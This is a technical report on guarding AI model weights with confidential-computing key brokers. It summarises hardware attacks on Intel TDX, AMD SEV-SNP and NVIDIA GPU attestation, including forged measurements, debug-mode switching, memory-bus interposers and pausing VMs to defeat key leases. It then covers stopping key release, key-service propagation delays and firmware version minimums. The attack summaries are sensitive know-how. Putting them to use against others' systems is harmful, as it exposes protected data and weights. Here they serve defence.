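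On Intel TDX, the team used it to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which allows the hypervisor to read the machine's memory. They also used it to start a virtual machine of their own and overwrite its measurement with that of a trusted one, after which TDX signed a valid report for their machine.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode would have prevented the first result but not the second. An owner who knew only that this mode "protects against DDRop" might keep releasing keys to machines that use it. Data keys already on those machines would be harder to steal, but the broker would still release new ones to a false TEE.

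DDRop did not extract the attestation key, so its false TEE needs a real TDX processor with an interposer attached. An attacker who buys one suitable server can still request every key that the broker's policy allows for that kind of machine.

### GPU evidence borrowed from another machine

TEE.fail showed that an owner cannot rely on an NVIDIA GPU's signed report once the CPU's attestation is broken, even though the attack breaks nothing in the GPU. The report proves that a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode answered the verifier's challenge, but not which virtual machine is using the chip. Only the software in the CPU's TEE attests to that, so an attacker who can sign TDX quotes can include a report from a GPU somewhere else.

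Chuang and colleagues tried this on dstack, Zhou and colleagues' key system. They presented a different computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a front end to a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking the virtual machine breaks both.

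A broker that requires both a CPU report and a GPU report is only as secure as the CPU report. Any attack that lets a fake TEE pass attestation gives the attacker control of the software that confirms the GPU is genuine. When a CPU family is compromised, the owner should count every server with that CPU as affected, however new its GPU.

A client can also attribute an attestation report to the wrong machine when no processor is broken. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so that the client checks a legitimate server's report but encrypts its data to a compromised server. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection,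 and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast.

A diverted connection has the same result for a key broker as a false TEE. Excluding a processor family or requiring newer firmware would not help here, because the protocol itself has to be fixed. An owner whose broker uses attested TLS needs to check how the broker ties the released key to the TEE that produced the report.

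### Attacks from the host's own software

When SEV-SNP starts, AMD's separate security processor fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of memory and what that owner may do with it. To write the table, the processor has to send data across the chip's internal interconnect, which AMD calls Infinity Fabric.

AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS or the hypervisor, yet both can change how the interconnect behaves. XCA, a website by researchers at ETH Zurich, therefore groups Fabricked and BreakFAST in one family. In these attacks, the security processor executes its instructions correctly, but its writes go to the wrong place or never arrive. Staleus and Mior exploit the same weakness in other ways. RMPocalypse, an October 2025 attack by some of the same researchers, had already corrupted the Reverse Map Table during start-up.

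Fabricked requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS but no physical access. Schlüter and colleagues tested it on one AMD EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 server processor. They first switched on debug mode in a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it. Each try had an even chance of success, so the expected average was 2 tries. Over 1,006 runs they needed 1.97 on average, and the whole attack took 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect a failed try, so the attacker can repeat it. They also gave a modified image the measurement of a harmless one, and this worked every time.

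A virtual machine's report shows whether debug mode is allowed, and the broker can refuse to release a key if it is. In the debug attack, however, the attacker switches the mode on after attestation. A stored report or release log entry showing "debug off" is therefore accurate for the moment of release, but it doesn't show whether debug mode stayed off afterward.

An attacker needs less access for BreakFAST, since control of the hypervisor is enough. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, tested it on an EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135. They enabled debug mode in all 100,000 trials, taking 3.2 milliseconds on average and 25 at worst. They then overwrote the measurement another 100,000 times, at about a millisecond each. AMD acknowledged the findings and assigned them two entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972.

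Staleus also requires control of only the hypervisor. It makes the security processor work with outdated copies of data, which lets the attacker alter what that processor stores about a virtual machine, including its attestation data and debug setting. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports success in every attempt on the same two models. AMD accepted that SEV-SNP is meant to protect against this attack and issued an advisory under CVE-2025-54509.

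These numbers show that the attacks are reliable, so a defender has little reason to hope that the attacker will crash the machine or leave traces. There is less evidence of how widely the attacks work. The experiments used two processor models and a few motherboards in a laboratory, and nobody has demonstrated the attacks on a commercial cloud. Schlüter and colleagues chose not to rent a cloud machine to try them, partly because corrupted firmware might have permanently disabled it.

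ETH Zurich researchers made Mior public in November 2026, and its headline result is strong enough to make it a good test of the four questions. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team read and changed a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, a malicious virtual machine produced reports that described a harmless image. Mior therefore answers the first question both ways, since it reads memory and lets a false TEE pass as genuine.

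The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which a server that runs AI models will generally have. All 1,000 successes came from one EPYC 9135 whose BIOS the team had modified to leave certain settings unlocked. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but could not test them because it had no such machine whose BIOS it could change. Ciphertext hiding did not stop this attack either.

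AMD lists SEV firmware dated 12 August as the fix. Server makers were to receive it in their platform firmware only in December, and customers get the BIOS update from those makers. An owner who read the bulletin in mid-November would have found a fix that few machines could yet have installed. The fix for Fabricked does not repair Mior, which is a separate flaw.

Five attacks on AMD's platform in little more than a year interfered with how the security processor sets up or uses its memory, and a patch for one did not close the next. That independence is the most important lesson of the series. XCA argues that the interconnect is too complex to test exhaustively or formally verify. An owner can reasonably resume key release after each fix, but should plan on having to stop again.

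### Leaks that do not touch attestation

Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, gives an attacker much less. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google found that a processor can leave parts of a virtual machine's saved state in its cache, where a malicious hypervisor can recover them. *SKYFALL*, the team's account, also describes leaks of AMD's decrypted microcode and of memory reserved for system firmware. The attack does not forge reports or extract the attestation key. In the earlier example, it would put K1, K3 and K4 at risk, but not K5.

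The team recovered a disk-encryption key, the same kind of secret as the data key for a weight file. But it had first changed the kernel of the victim's virtual machine to pause when the key was in the processor's registers. According to The Hacker News, the researchers say a real attacker could use an existing tool to step through an unmodified machine until the key appears. That is plausible, but they did not demonstrate the complete attack on an unmodified virtual machine. Skyfall can also read memory, with restrictions.

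An owner should still treat data keys on affected machines as exposed if the host's operator might be hostile, because the weakness is real, the missing step uses a published tool, and the attacker needs only 32 bytes. AMD lists a microcode fix for Skyfall dated 12 August, and planned to deliver platform firmware to server makers in November. Mior's fix is in the SEV firmware and Skyfall's is in the microcode, so a broker has to check two version numbers to exclude machines that lack either fix.

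StackWarp, from January 2026, is harder to classify. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a flaw in AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors that lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. The machine's report remains accurate because the approved software did start, and the host takes over only afterward. For the weights, StackWarp therefore belongs with the memory reads, because the attacker can take any keys the broker releases to that machine but does not gain an identity that could be used to request others.

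StackWarp also shows that evidence other than a version number can be useful. In idw's *StackWarp* (2026), Ruiyi Zhang, who helped discover the flaw, advises operators to install the available updates and to consider disabling hyperthreading for virtual machines with high integrity requirements. Hyperthreading lets one processor core run two tasks at once. Giersfeld and colleagues explain that on AMD, the report includes the virtual machine's policy on hyperthreading. A broker can therefore refuse machines that allow it without trusting the operator's word.

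### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not regard interposer attacks as flaws in their products. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it would release no mitigation for Battering RAM because the attack lies outside its published threat model. It gave the same answer to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel declined to assign a CVE number to WireTap or Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position after the attack had reached Intel's newer processors.

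The vendors have a fair point that they documented the limits of their products. Intel cites a 2021 paper in which it had already said that this type of memory encryption offers limited secrecy against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data.

The researchers reply that people rely on TEEs in settings where attackers may have physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose employees can reach the machines. They list a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access as realistic ways to install an interposer. Chuang and colleagues make a related argument about blockchain networks. Many of these networks accept any machine with a trusted attestation status, regardless of its location. Their operators used to dismiss physical attacks as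 expensive laboratory work, but they can no longer do so now that an attack costs under $1,000.

For model weights, the researchers have the stronger argument whenever the server is on the customer's premises. A threat model that rules out physical attacks by whoever houses the machine leaves out the party the encryption is supposed to stop. The attack equipment costs less than many server components, and the customer has all the time it needs. An owner who ships weights to customers should take "out of scope" in a bulletin to mean that the hardware is vulnerable and no fix is coming.

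The vendors' assumption is more reasonable in a large commercial data centre. Guards, cameras and staff procedures make it difficult to install an interposer unnoticed, and a provider that installed one itself would risk its business. The owner then depends on the provider's physical security and needs to know that the server is in the provider's building.

As Flashbots, a research organisation that works on Ethereum, points out, an ordinary attestation report from a garage looks the same as one from a well-guarded data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes additional evidence that ties a virtual machine to a particular data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest either checking the location in this way or, more strictly, releasing secrets only to individual processors that the owner knows are in secure places. Similarly, Intel advises that platform owners can use their processors' certificates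 to show which machines they control, and that relying parties should find out how those machines are physically protected before trusting them.

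## Deciding when to stop key release, and stopping it

Once the owner knows which keys an attacker could take and what access the attack requires, it can stop releasing keys to the affected platform immediately, set a date for stopping, or continue under stricter conditions.

### A rule for the decision

The kind of break determines how much a stop can achieve. It prevents forged reports from obtaining keys, but it does not protect keys already on servers whose memory the attacker can read. The decision also depends on who controls the hypervisor and the building, whether exploit code is public, whether attestation reports will show a fix, and what the weights are worth. A reasonable rule is:

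- Stop at once if somebody the owner does not trust may have the access that the attack requires, and the broker cannot reliably tell that person's machines from safe ones.
- Stop after a deadline if only a party with much to lose, such as a large cloud provider, has that access, nobody has published exploit code, and the vendor has announced a fix that reports will show. The owner should stop early if code appears, and should not extend the deadline if the fix is late.
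- Continue with added conditions if the owner itself controls the required access and the broker can restrict release to the owner's machines.

Once exploit code is public, anyone with administrator rights on a suitable host can attempt an attack that previously took a research team. The absence of public code is only weak reassurance, because a skilled attacker can often rebuild the attack from the paper. When it is unclear whether to stop key release, the decision should depend on how valuable the weights are. A developer should stop key release early for its best unreleased model, but has little reason to stop it for a model that it will publish next month.

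Suppose a developer rents SEV-SNP servers from a cloud provider, and the developer's broker releases keys to any SEV-SNP machine that reports the approved image. Researchers then publish an attack like BreakFAST, which needs only control of the hypervisor, and no fix is available. The attacker could be one of the provider's employees or an intruder on one of its hosts. It could also be somebody who bought a suitable server, because the broker accepts any chip of that type. The only remaining safeguard would be the broker's check of who is requesting the key, which an attacker could pass with stolen credentials.

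The developer should stop releasing keys to SEV-SNP servers at once. If SEV-SNP is platform X in the earlier example, this protects K5, which no server has received yet. K1, K3 and K4 are still at risk because BreakFAST also reads memory, so the developer should start replacement servers on another platform and shut down the SEV-SNP ones as soon as it can.

Suppose the developer runs TDX servers in its own guarded building, and researchers publish a memory-bus attack like TEE.fail. Intel plans no fix, so stopping key release would mean keeping it stopped until the developer replaced the hardware. To attack these servers, an attacker would have to enter the building, where the developer controls access, and install an interposer.

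The broker still needs to change immediately, because an attacker can use a key extracted from a similar processor elsewhere to sign a valid report. It should accept only chips on the developer's own list, and only requests from the developer's internal network. Intel's certificate ties the extracted key to the chip it came from, so the attacker cannot use it to pose as a listed chip. The broker can continue releasing keys under these restrictions if the developer also inspects servers on delivery and requires two people for any maintenance.

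If the developer has also shipped the model to a customer's data centre, the customer has the physical access that the attack requires. The developer should stop releasing keys to those machines at once, even though the hardware and the attack are the same as elsewhere.

### The argument for keeping the service running

Stopping key release is sure to cause disruption, while the theft it is meant to prevent may never happen. Nobody has shown the recent attacks on AMD's platform outside a laboratory, and the flaws existed before anybody published them. An owner who stopped key release after every paper would have done so at least five times on SEV-SNP in little more than a year, sometimes for months while fixes reached server makers.

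Those are good reasons not to stop automatically, but stolen weights cannot be recovered, whereas an outage ends when key release resumes. To compare the two losses roughly, let *V* be the loss from a theft, *C* the loss from stopping, and *p* the amount by which stopping reduces the probability of theft. Stopping is worthwhile if *p* × *V* > *C*.

For example, if a theft would cost $1 billion and a 30-day stop costs $200,000 a day, *C* is $6 million and the break-even value of *p* is 0.6%. Nobody can estimate *p* that precisely, but if the owner's broker accepts forged reports from any SEV-SNP machine, a stop probably reduces the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. In the guarded building, with a list of accepted chips, the reduction may well be smaller than that.

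Stopping key release is also less disruptive at first than switching the service off, because running servers continue until they restart. If 2% of the running servers restart on an average day and cannot get their keys again, a fleet of 200 falls to about 160 after 11 days and 109 after 30. An owner with 20% spare capacity therefore has about 11 days to move to another platform. If the attack reads memory and the operator may be hostile, the owner must shut down the running servers too and loses that time.

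### Refusing requests at the key broker

The most selective way to stop key release is a deny rule in the broker. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in TEEs, has a broker called Trustee with a built-in rule that refuses every request. Confidential Containers' *Policies* also gives examples of rules that depend on the processor type, so an owner can refuse SEV-SNP machines and keep serving TDX ones. It would be a mistake to return in a hurry to Trustee's default rule, which accepts evidence from any real TEE without checking how up to date the machine is.

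Azure attaches a release policy to each key. These policies support only tests for equality, so the owner cannot write "any platform except SEV-SNP" and has to delete the entry that admits SEV-SNP. If that is the only entry, the owner can add a condition on a claim that no report contains, because a condition on a missing claim counts as unmet, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*. If the owner has made the policy immutable, they must disable the key or withdraw permission instead.

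Trustee and Azure both split key release between two services. An attestation service checks the hardware evidence and issues a signed token, and a key service releases the key to whoever presents an acceptable token. If the owner tightens only the attestation service's rules, tokens issued earlier remain valid until they expire. Microsoft's tokens last 8 hours, while a sample Trustee configuration from Red Hat sets a 5-minute lifetime. The owner should therefore change the key service's rule, which also applies to tokens already issued.

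A deny rule does not stop people or services that can use the master key without going through the broker, such as an administrator or a forgotten backup service.

### Disabling the master key or withdrawing permission

Disabling the master key closes those other routes, and the owner can re-enable the key later. The change takes time to reach all of a provider's servers. AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* gives the delay as typically less than a few seconds, but several minutes in some cases. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, a disabled key version typically keeps working for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. On Google Cloud, the owner disables each key version separately, so they have to find every version that wraps an affected data key.

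Disabling the master key also cuts off healthy platforms that share it, and it prevents the owner from rewrapping data keys, because rewrapping starts by decrypting them.

Disabling the master key achieves less if the key has already left the key service. In Microsoft's worked example of attested release, the vault exports an RSA private key to the virtual machine. If an owner uses such a key to wrap data keys, each approved machine can unwrap all of them. If an attacker copies the RSA key, disabling it in the vault does not protect the data keys already wrapped under it, and the owner needs to wrap new data keys under a different key.

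Withdrawing the broker's permission to use the master key is often better than disabling the key, because the owner's staff can keep their own permission and continue rewrapping. Google Cloud also recommends withdrawing permission to cover the delay in disabling a key. According to its key management pages, permission changes take effect within seconds, but its page on permissions, *Access change propagation* (updated in August 2026), gives a typical delay of 2 minutes and a possible delay of 7 minutes or longer. An owner should plan for the longer delay.

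Permissions granted through a group can take much longer to withdraw. Google Cloud warns that delays of hours are possible and that removing a member generally takes longer than adding one. On Azure, removing a role takes up to 10 minutes, but changing the group membership of a managed identity (the account Azure gives to a virtual machine or service) can take several hours to have effect. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* says this is because the services behind managed identities keep a cache for about 24 hours. Owners can avoid this delay by granting the permission to use weight keys directly to each broker or machine.

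### Scheduling deletion

Deleting the master key stops release no faster than disabling it. AWS blocks all use of a key as soon as somebody schedules its deletion, then destroys it after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), which can run up to 24 hours longer than scheduled. The owner can cancel the deletion during the waiting period but cannot recover the key afterwards.

Google Cloud also waits 30 days by default before destroying a key, and owners can set a different period only when they create the key. According to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*, key material can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction time, though the customer can no longer recover it.

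Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 7 to 90 days (90 by default). But a user with the right permission can purge a deleted key immediately unless the owner has turned on purge protection, which is off by default. An owner should turn it on for any vault that holds a master key for weights, because otherwise an intruder with administrator rights could destroy the key within minutes.

Suppose one master key wraps the data keys K1, K3 and K4, and the owner destroys it before rewrapping them. An attacker who copied K1 can still decrypt the weights, but the owner may no longer be able to. If the owner has another copy of the weights or of the data keys, it suffers only an outage. Otherwise, it loses the model. Even a backup of the master key's raw material may not help. AWS binds each ciphertext to the identity of the key that made it, so a new symmetric key with the same material cannot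 decrypt the old data keys.

It is also hard to prove that nobody needs a master key. AWS does not record how many ciphertexts a key has produced. The date of last use can mislead, because a server may request the key when it starts and then run for months without requesting it again.

The safe order is to rewrap every data key the owner still needs, test that the rewrapped keys work, disable the old master key, and watch the logs for failed requests before scheduling the old key's deletion. Google Cloud recommends watching for as long as the slowest process takes, so a key that a quarterly job uses should stay disabled until that job has run successfully. The same applies to the weights of old models that the owner keeps in case it has to withdraw a new one.

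### Why running servers are unaffected

All four measures act on requests for a key, and a model server that is already running doesn't need to make one. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes the same behavior with an encrypted disk. When a virtual machine attaches the disk, AWS decrypts the disk's data key and keeps it in the server's hardware. If the owner then disables the master key, the machine can still read from and write to the disk. If somebody detaches the disk, however, attempts to attach it again fail.

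Some cloud providers also shut down a virtual machine when the owner disables the key that protects its disk. Microsoft does this automatically, and disk access generally starts to fail after an hour. Google Cloud offers a similar setting, but it is off by default. Encrypting a server's system disk with such a key lets the owner shut the server down remotely, as long as the provider is honest. It also means that disabling the wrong key can take down a healthy service.

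### Leases, repeated attestation and forced restarts

An owner can also design its servers to need the broker's approval to keep running. A key lease, such as the one the Weight Custody Manifest requires, makes the server stop and wipe the key unless it renews its authorisation in time. Repeated attestation makes the server produce a new attestation report at intervals, often as a condition of renewal. A forced restart clears the server's memory, so the server has to attest and request the key again.

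| Measure | If the operator is honest | If the operator is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Key lease | The server stops within one lease period | The operator can copy the key first, or pause the machine before the lease expires |
| Repeated attestation | The broker finds servers with outdated firmware or unapproved software | Forged reports still pass if the break affects attestation |
| Forced restart | The server loses its key and cannot get it back while release is stopped | The operator can ignore the order or copy the memory first |

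If the operator is honest, the main choice is how long each lease lasts. Suppose each lease lasts 60 minutes and servers renew after 30. When the owner stops renewals, every server has between 30 and 60 minutes left, so all of them stop within an hour. The service can also survive a broker failure of up to 30 minutes. A 10-minute lease with renewal after 5 would stop the servers sooner, but a broker failure of just over 5 minutes would start to shut down the whole service.

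A hostile operator can defeat a lease without first breaking the TEE. The hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine runs, so the operator can pause the machine a minute before the lease expires. This prevents the software from wiping the key, which stays in encrypted memory while the operator waits for a working attack. The owner sees only that the server has stopped responding, as it would after a crash. Once the TEE is broken, the owner should therefore treat any server that disappeared without confirming its shutdown as still holding the key.

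Restarts depend on the operator in the same way. On rented servers, the developer orders the restart through the provider's control panel, and an honest provider carries it out. On a customer's premises, the developer can only ask the customer to restart the machine. Microsoft's confidential virtual machines attest when they boot, and the resulting token releases the keys for the machine's disk, so restarting one forces a new check.

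All three measures are still worth having. Most operators are honest, and each server that wipes its weights promptly is one fewer target for an intruder who arrives later.

### Checking that release has stopped

The owner should test that key release has stopped by sending a key request from a real machine of the affected type. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes such a test for Trustee, where a working broker returns "Access denied by policy". A connection error would show only that the client could not reach the broker, which might still be releasing keys to other clients.

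NVIDIA designed its test to show that a new installation works. The test can't show that a stop worked, because its client always sends fake evidence, which Trustee's default rule rejects anyway. To test a stop, the owner needs genuine evidence from an affected TEE that would have received a key before the stop. The TEE should request a dummy data key with the same release policy and master key as the real ones, so that a failed stop doesn't send a real key to a vulnerable machine. If the owner has stopped key release to only one platform, a machine on another platform should still receive the dummy key.

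A single refused request does not show that key release has stopped, because the change may reach the provider's servers at different times. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* (May 2026) describes tests in which researchers deleted Google API keys, then sent three to five requests per second until every request had failed for several minutes. Over ten trials, the deleted keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes, although Google told users on deletion that the keys could no longer be used. API keys are login credentials, not encryption keys, so these delays may not apply to a key service, but the owner can test one the same way.

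The owner should then search for copies that make a new release unnecessary:

- data keys that the broker keeps in its own memory to answer requests faster;
- attestation tokens that have not expired, if any service still accepts them;
- second brokers, test systems and backup sites with an older policy;
- snapshots of virtual machines or disks that contain an unwrapped data key;
- backups of hardware security modules, which on AWS can still contain a master key after its deletion.

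Finally, the owner should check the release log for the last key the broker released to the affected platform. Releases may have continued for minutes or hours after the order to stop, and every data key released in that time belongs on the list of exposed keys.

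## Raising the minimum security version

An owner who has stopped releasing keys to a platform will want to resume once the vendor has a fix. To keep this safe, the key broker must release keys only to fixed machines, usually by refusing any machine whose report shows a security version number below a chosen minimum. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA provide this information in different ways, and a missing fix can go undetected for a year under Intel's default settings.

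### Intel's TCB recovery

Intel's process for issuing a fix and making attestation show which machines have it is called a TCB recovery. It has four steps:

1. Intel releases new firmware and raises the security version number of the component it has fixed. This may be the microcode (the updatable code inside the processor), a module in the BIOS, or the TDX module, which is the software that manages TDX virtual machines.
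2. The server's operator installs the new firmware.
3. Intel issues new certificates for the keys that certify each processor's attestation keys, and publishes a new version table for each processor model.
4. The verifier compares the machine's version numbers with the table and returns a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

Each row of the table lists a minimum version for every component. The verifier starts with the newest row and stops at the first one in which the machine meets every minimum. A simplified example with two components shows what happens when Intel publishes a new table:

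| Microcode | TDX module | Status in the old table | Status in the new table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | No such row | UpToDate |
| 7 | 4 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 4 | 4 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

A machine with microcode 7 and TDX module 4 is "UpToDate" under the old table and "OutOfDate" under the new one, although the machine has not changed. Newer microcode alone would not help, because the TDX module would still be too old for the first row.

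According to Intel, "UpToDate" means that the machine has the latest fixes and no known security advisory applies to it. A machine with the latest firmware can still be rated "ConfigurationNeeded" if a hardware setting, such as hyperthreading, leaves it exposed, or "SWHardeningNeeded" if only changes to the software inside the TEE can close the remaining vulnerabilities.

A fully patched machine may therefore never become "UpToDate", and a broker that accepts only that status would always refuse it. Intel supplies no data for checking whether the software in the TEE contains the necessary changes. The owner of the weights can check this itself, because it builds or approves the image.

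### Recovery 21 and the 12-month gap

Intel's recovery number 21 fixes flaws in the TDX module. Intel (2026) rated one of the advisories it addresses high severity, and that advisory includes a flaw that could give a malicious hypervisor extra privileges. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the fixed module as version 1.5.24 for 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors, 1.5.25 for Xeon 6 with E-cores, and 2.0.14 for Xeon 6 with P-cores.

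Intel published the new tables on 10 February 2026. A verifier downloads tables from Intel's Provisioning Certification Service with an optional setting called "update". The value "early" returns the newest table. The default, "standard", returns a table only once it has been public for 12 months, so a verifier using the default will not get the recovery 21 tables until 10 February 2027.

| Period | Recovery used with "early" | Recovery used by default |
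|---|---|---|
| 10 February to 12 May 2026 | 21 | 18 |
| 13 May to 11 August 2026 | 21 | 19 |
| 12 August 2026 to 9 February 2027 | 21, or a later one | 20 |
| From 10 February 2027 | 21, or a later one | 21 |

In December 2026, a verifier with the default setting still accepts a TDX machine that meets recovery 20 but lacks the fixes in recovery 21, which have been public for ten months. In spring 2026, the default was three recoveries behind.

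*Act now* (Beekman, 2025) reports that the gap between the valid tables was once at most six weeks. Intel extended it to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months for the November 2024 recovery.

A verifier that asks for the "early" table may still get the older one if its tables come from the operator. The operator may run the cache that answers the verifier's requests, or send the table with the attestation report. Intel signs both the old and the new table and treats both as valid, so the older one passes a check of its signature and expiry date. An operator can therefore supply the older table to postpone an update or keep an exploitable machine in service.

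Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation services and reported this problem to Intel in September 2024. At that time, a verifier that relied only on Intel's root certificate could not tell which table was newer. In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of evaluation numbers, which identify the recovery each table belongs to. A verifier can now check the number in the table it receives and reject the table if the number is too low. For recovery 21, the owner should set the lowest acceptable number to 21, wherever the table comes from.

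A verifier can also request a table by its evaluation number. The Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that this is useful when two recoveries fall within the same 12 months. If Intel published recovery 22 in January 2027, "early" would return 22 and the default would return 20. An owner whose machines were not ready for 22 could still enforce 21 by requesting that number.

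Intel's list of TCB recoveries ends at 21, but Intel (2026) announced plans for another on 11 August 2026, when it disclosed a microcode flaw in Xeon 6 processors with TDX. It did not give a date for the recovery.

On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed further TDX module flaws, rated high, in versions up to 1.5.28 on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and up to 2.0.16 on Xeon 6 with P-cores. The module versions that satisfy recovery 21 therefore also have known flaws. Until a later recovery covers these flaws, a machine with module 1.5.24 can be "UpToDate" even under the "early" table. An owner who does not want to wait can keep their own list of acceptable TDX modules, because a TDX report includes a measurement of the module.

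The newest table can also be wrong. In the "early" tables for recovery 19, Intel mistakenly required a BIOS update on some processors where a runtime update was enough, according to Scott_R_Intel in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. The mistake dated from mid-May 2025, and Intel planned to correct it on 8 August. In the meantime, a strict broker would have refused machines that had the fix. An owner should test a new table on a few machines of each model before enforcing it. Still, an occasional mistake like this is a much smaller problem than accepting unpatched machines for a year.

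Owners who use a verification service need to find out which table it applies. Intel's service, Trust Authority, uses the newest table as soon as Intel publishes it, but other services may not. In its review of TDX 1.5, Google accepts that customers can delegate verification but insists that they remain responsible for deciding whether to trust a machine.

### AMD's versioned signing key

AMD has no equivalent of Intel's default table, so the owner chooses the minimum versions. An SEV-SNP chip signs its reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on the chip's firmware versions, so the signature shows which versions the chip has.

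Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how first-generation SEV-SNP chips derive this key. The calculation uses a hash function *H*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It starts in the boot ROM, code that AMD builds into the chip and cannot change later, and proceeds as follows for a bootloader with security version *v*:

1. The boot ROM takes the chip's secret as the starting value, *T*₂₅₅.
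2. It hashes this value repeatedly, so that *T*₂₅₄ = *H*(*T*₂₅₅), *T*₂₅₃ = *H*(*T*₂₅₄), and so on down the chain.
3. It calculates the bootloader's seed by putting a string of zeros in front of *T*ᵥ and hashing the result.
4. It blocks further access to the chip's secret, erases the values for all versions above *v*, and passes the bootloader its seed along with *T*ᵥ₋₁, the next value down the chain.

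Suppose bootloader version 22 has a flaw that version 24 fixes. *T*₂₄ is the chip's secret hashed 231 times, and *T*₂₂ is the secret hashed 233 times. Version 22 receives its own seed and *T*₂₁. To calculate the seed for version 24, it would need *T*₂₄, which it could get only by reversing the hash function.

Firmware version 24 receives its own seed and *T*₂₃. It can hash *T*₂₃ once to get *T*₂₂, then use *T*₂₂ to calculate the seed for version 22. Firmware can therefore sign as an older version but not as a newer one. This protection fails if someone extracts the chip's secret, because they can then calculate the key for every version.

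The bootloader then uses its seed to start a second chain, for the SEV firmware version. The SEV firmware does the same for the microcode, and the last seed produces the signing key. An attacker who controls bootloader version 22 can therefore calculate valid seeds for any version of the SEV firmware and the microcode. The attacker's report would have to show bootloader 22, but could show the newest version of everything else. The broker must set a minimum for the component that had the flaw, because a high version number in another component doesn't show that the flawed one was updated.

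To check a signature, the verifier needs AMD's certificate for that chip and those versions. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) explains that AMD generates each certificate on request, and that customers can fetch certificates for versions above the current firmware to prepare for an update. To confirm that the chip runs version 24, the verifier therefore needs a report signed with the matching key, not just the certificate for that version.

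The report lists several sets of versions, which can differ after an update. Asad and colleagues distinguish four:

- The current versions are those running when the chip makes the report.
- The reported versions are those behind the signing key, and they may be older than the current ones.
- The committed versions are the lowest to which the operator can return.
- The launch versions are those that were running when the virtual machine started.

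A broker should apply its minimum to the reported versions, because the signature proves those versions. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the host can choose the reported versions, so a hostile operator can make a machine look older than it is, but not newer. If an honest operator forgets to raise them after an update, the broker will refuse a machine that has the fix.

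According to the Linux kernel documentation, the operator can correct this with a "commit" command, which raises the reported versions to match the installed firmware and prevents a return to earlier firmware. It is therefore sensible to test new firmware before committing it.

### NVIDIA's driver and firmware manifests

NVIDIA publishes signed manifests of expected GPU measurements, one for each driver version and one for each version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier selects the two manifests that match the versions in the GPU's evidence, checks their signatures, and compares the GPU's measurements with the expected values.

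A match shows that the driver and VBIOS are genuine NVIDIA releases, but not that they are recent. A driver with a known flaw still matches its own manifest, and the check fails only if NVIDIA has revoked the manifest. The owner therefore needs to set its own minimum versions for the driver and VBIOS.

The owner can also exclude an old driver by withdrawing approval of any virtual machine image that contains it. The VBIOS is outside the image, and the server's operator has to update it.

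### Runtime updates and reboots

How long it takes to fix a fleet depends mainly on whether the operator can install the update while the servers are running. Intel's list of recoveries gives the type of update for each flaw and processor model. For AMD, Shen and Qin describe both runtime and BIOS updates, but the security bulletin for a particular flaw may require a BIOS update.

| What needs updating | What the operator does | Effect on running TEEs |
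|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX module | Loads the new module at runtime if the hypervisor supports it, otherwise reboots | They continue, or stop for the reboot |
| Intel microcode for SGX that the operating system can load | Loads it, stops all enclaves, runs an instruction that updates the security version, and starts the enclaves again | Enclaves stop briefly |
| Intel microcode that must come from the BIOS | Installs a new BIOS and reboots | They stop |
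| Intel's authenticated code module, which runs during start-up | Installs a new BIOS and does a cold reset | They stop |
| AMD SEV firmware or microcode | Loads it at runtime, or installs a new BIOS and reboots | They continue, or stop for the reboot |

Recovery 21 needs only a new TDX module, so an operator with a suitable hypervisor can complete it without interrupting any virtual machine. Recovery 20 also included microcode that some processors could load only from the BIOS, so operators of those machines had to wait for the server maker's BIOS update and then reboot.

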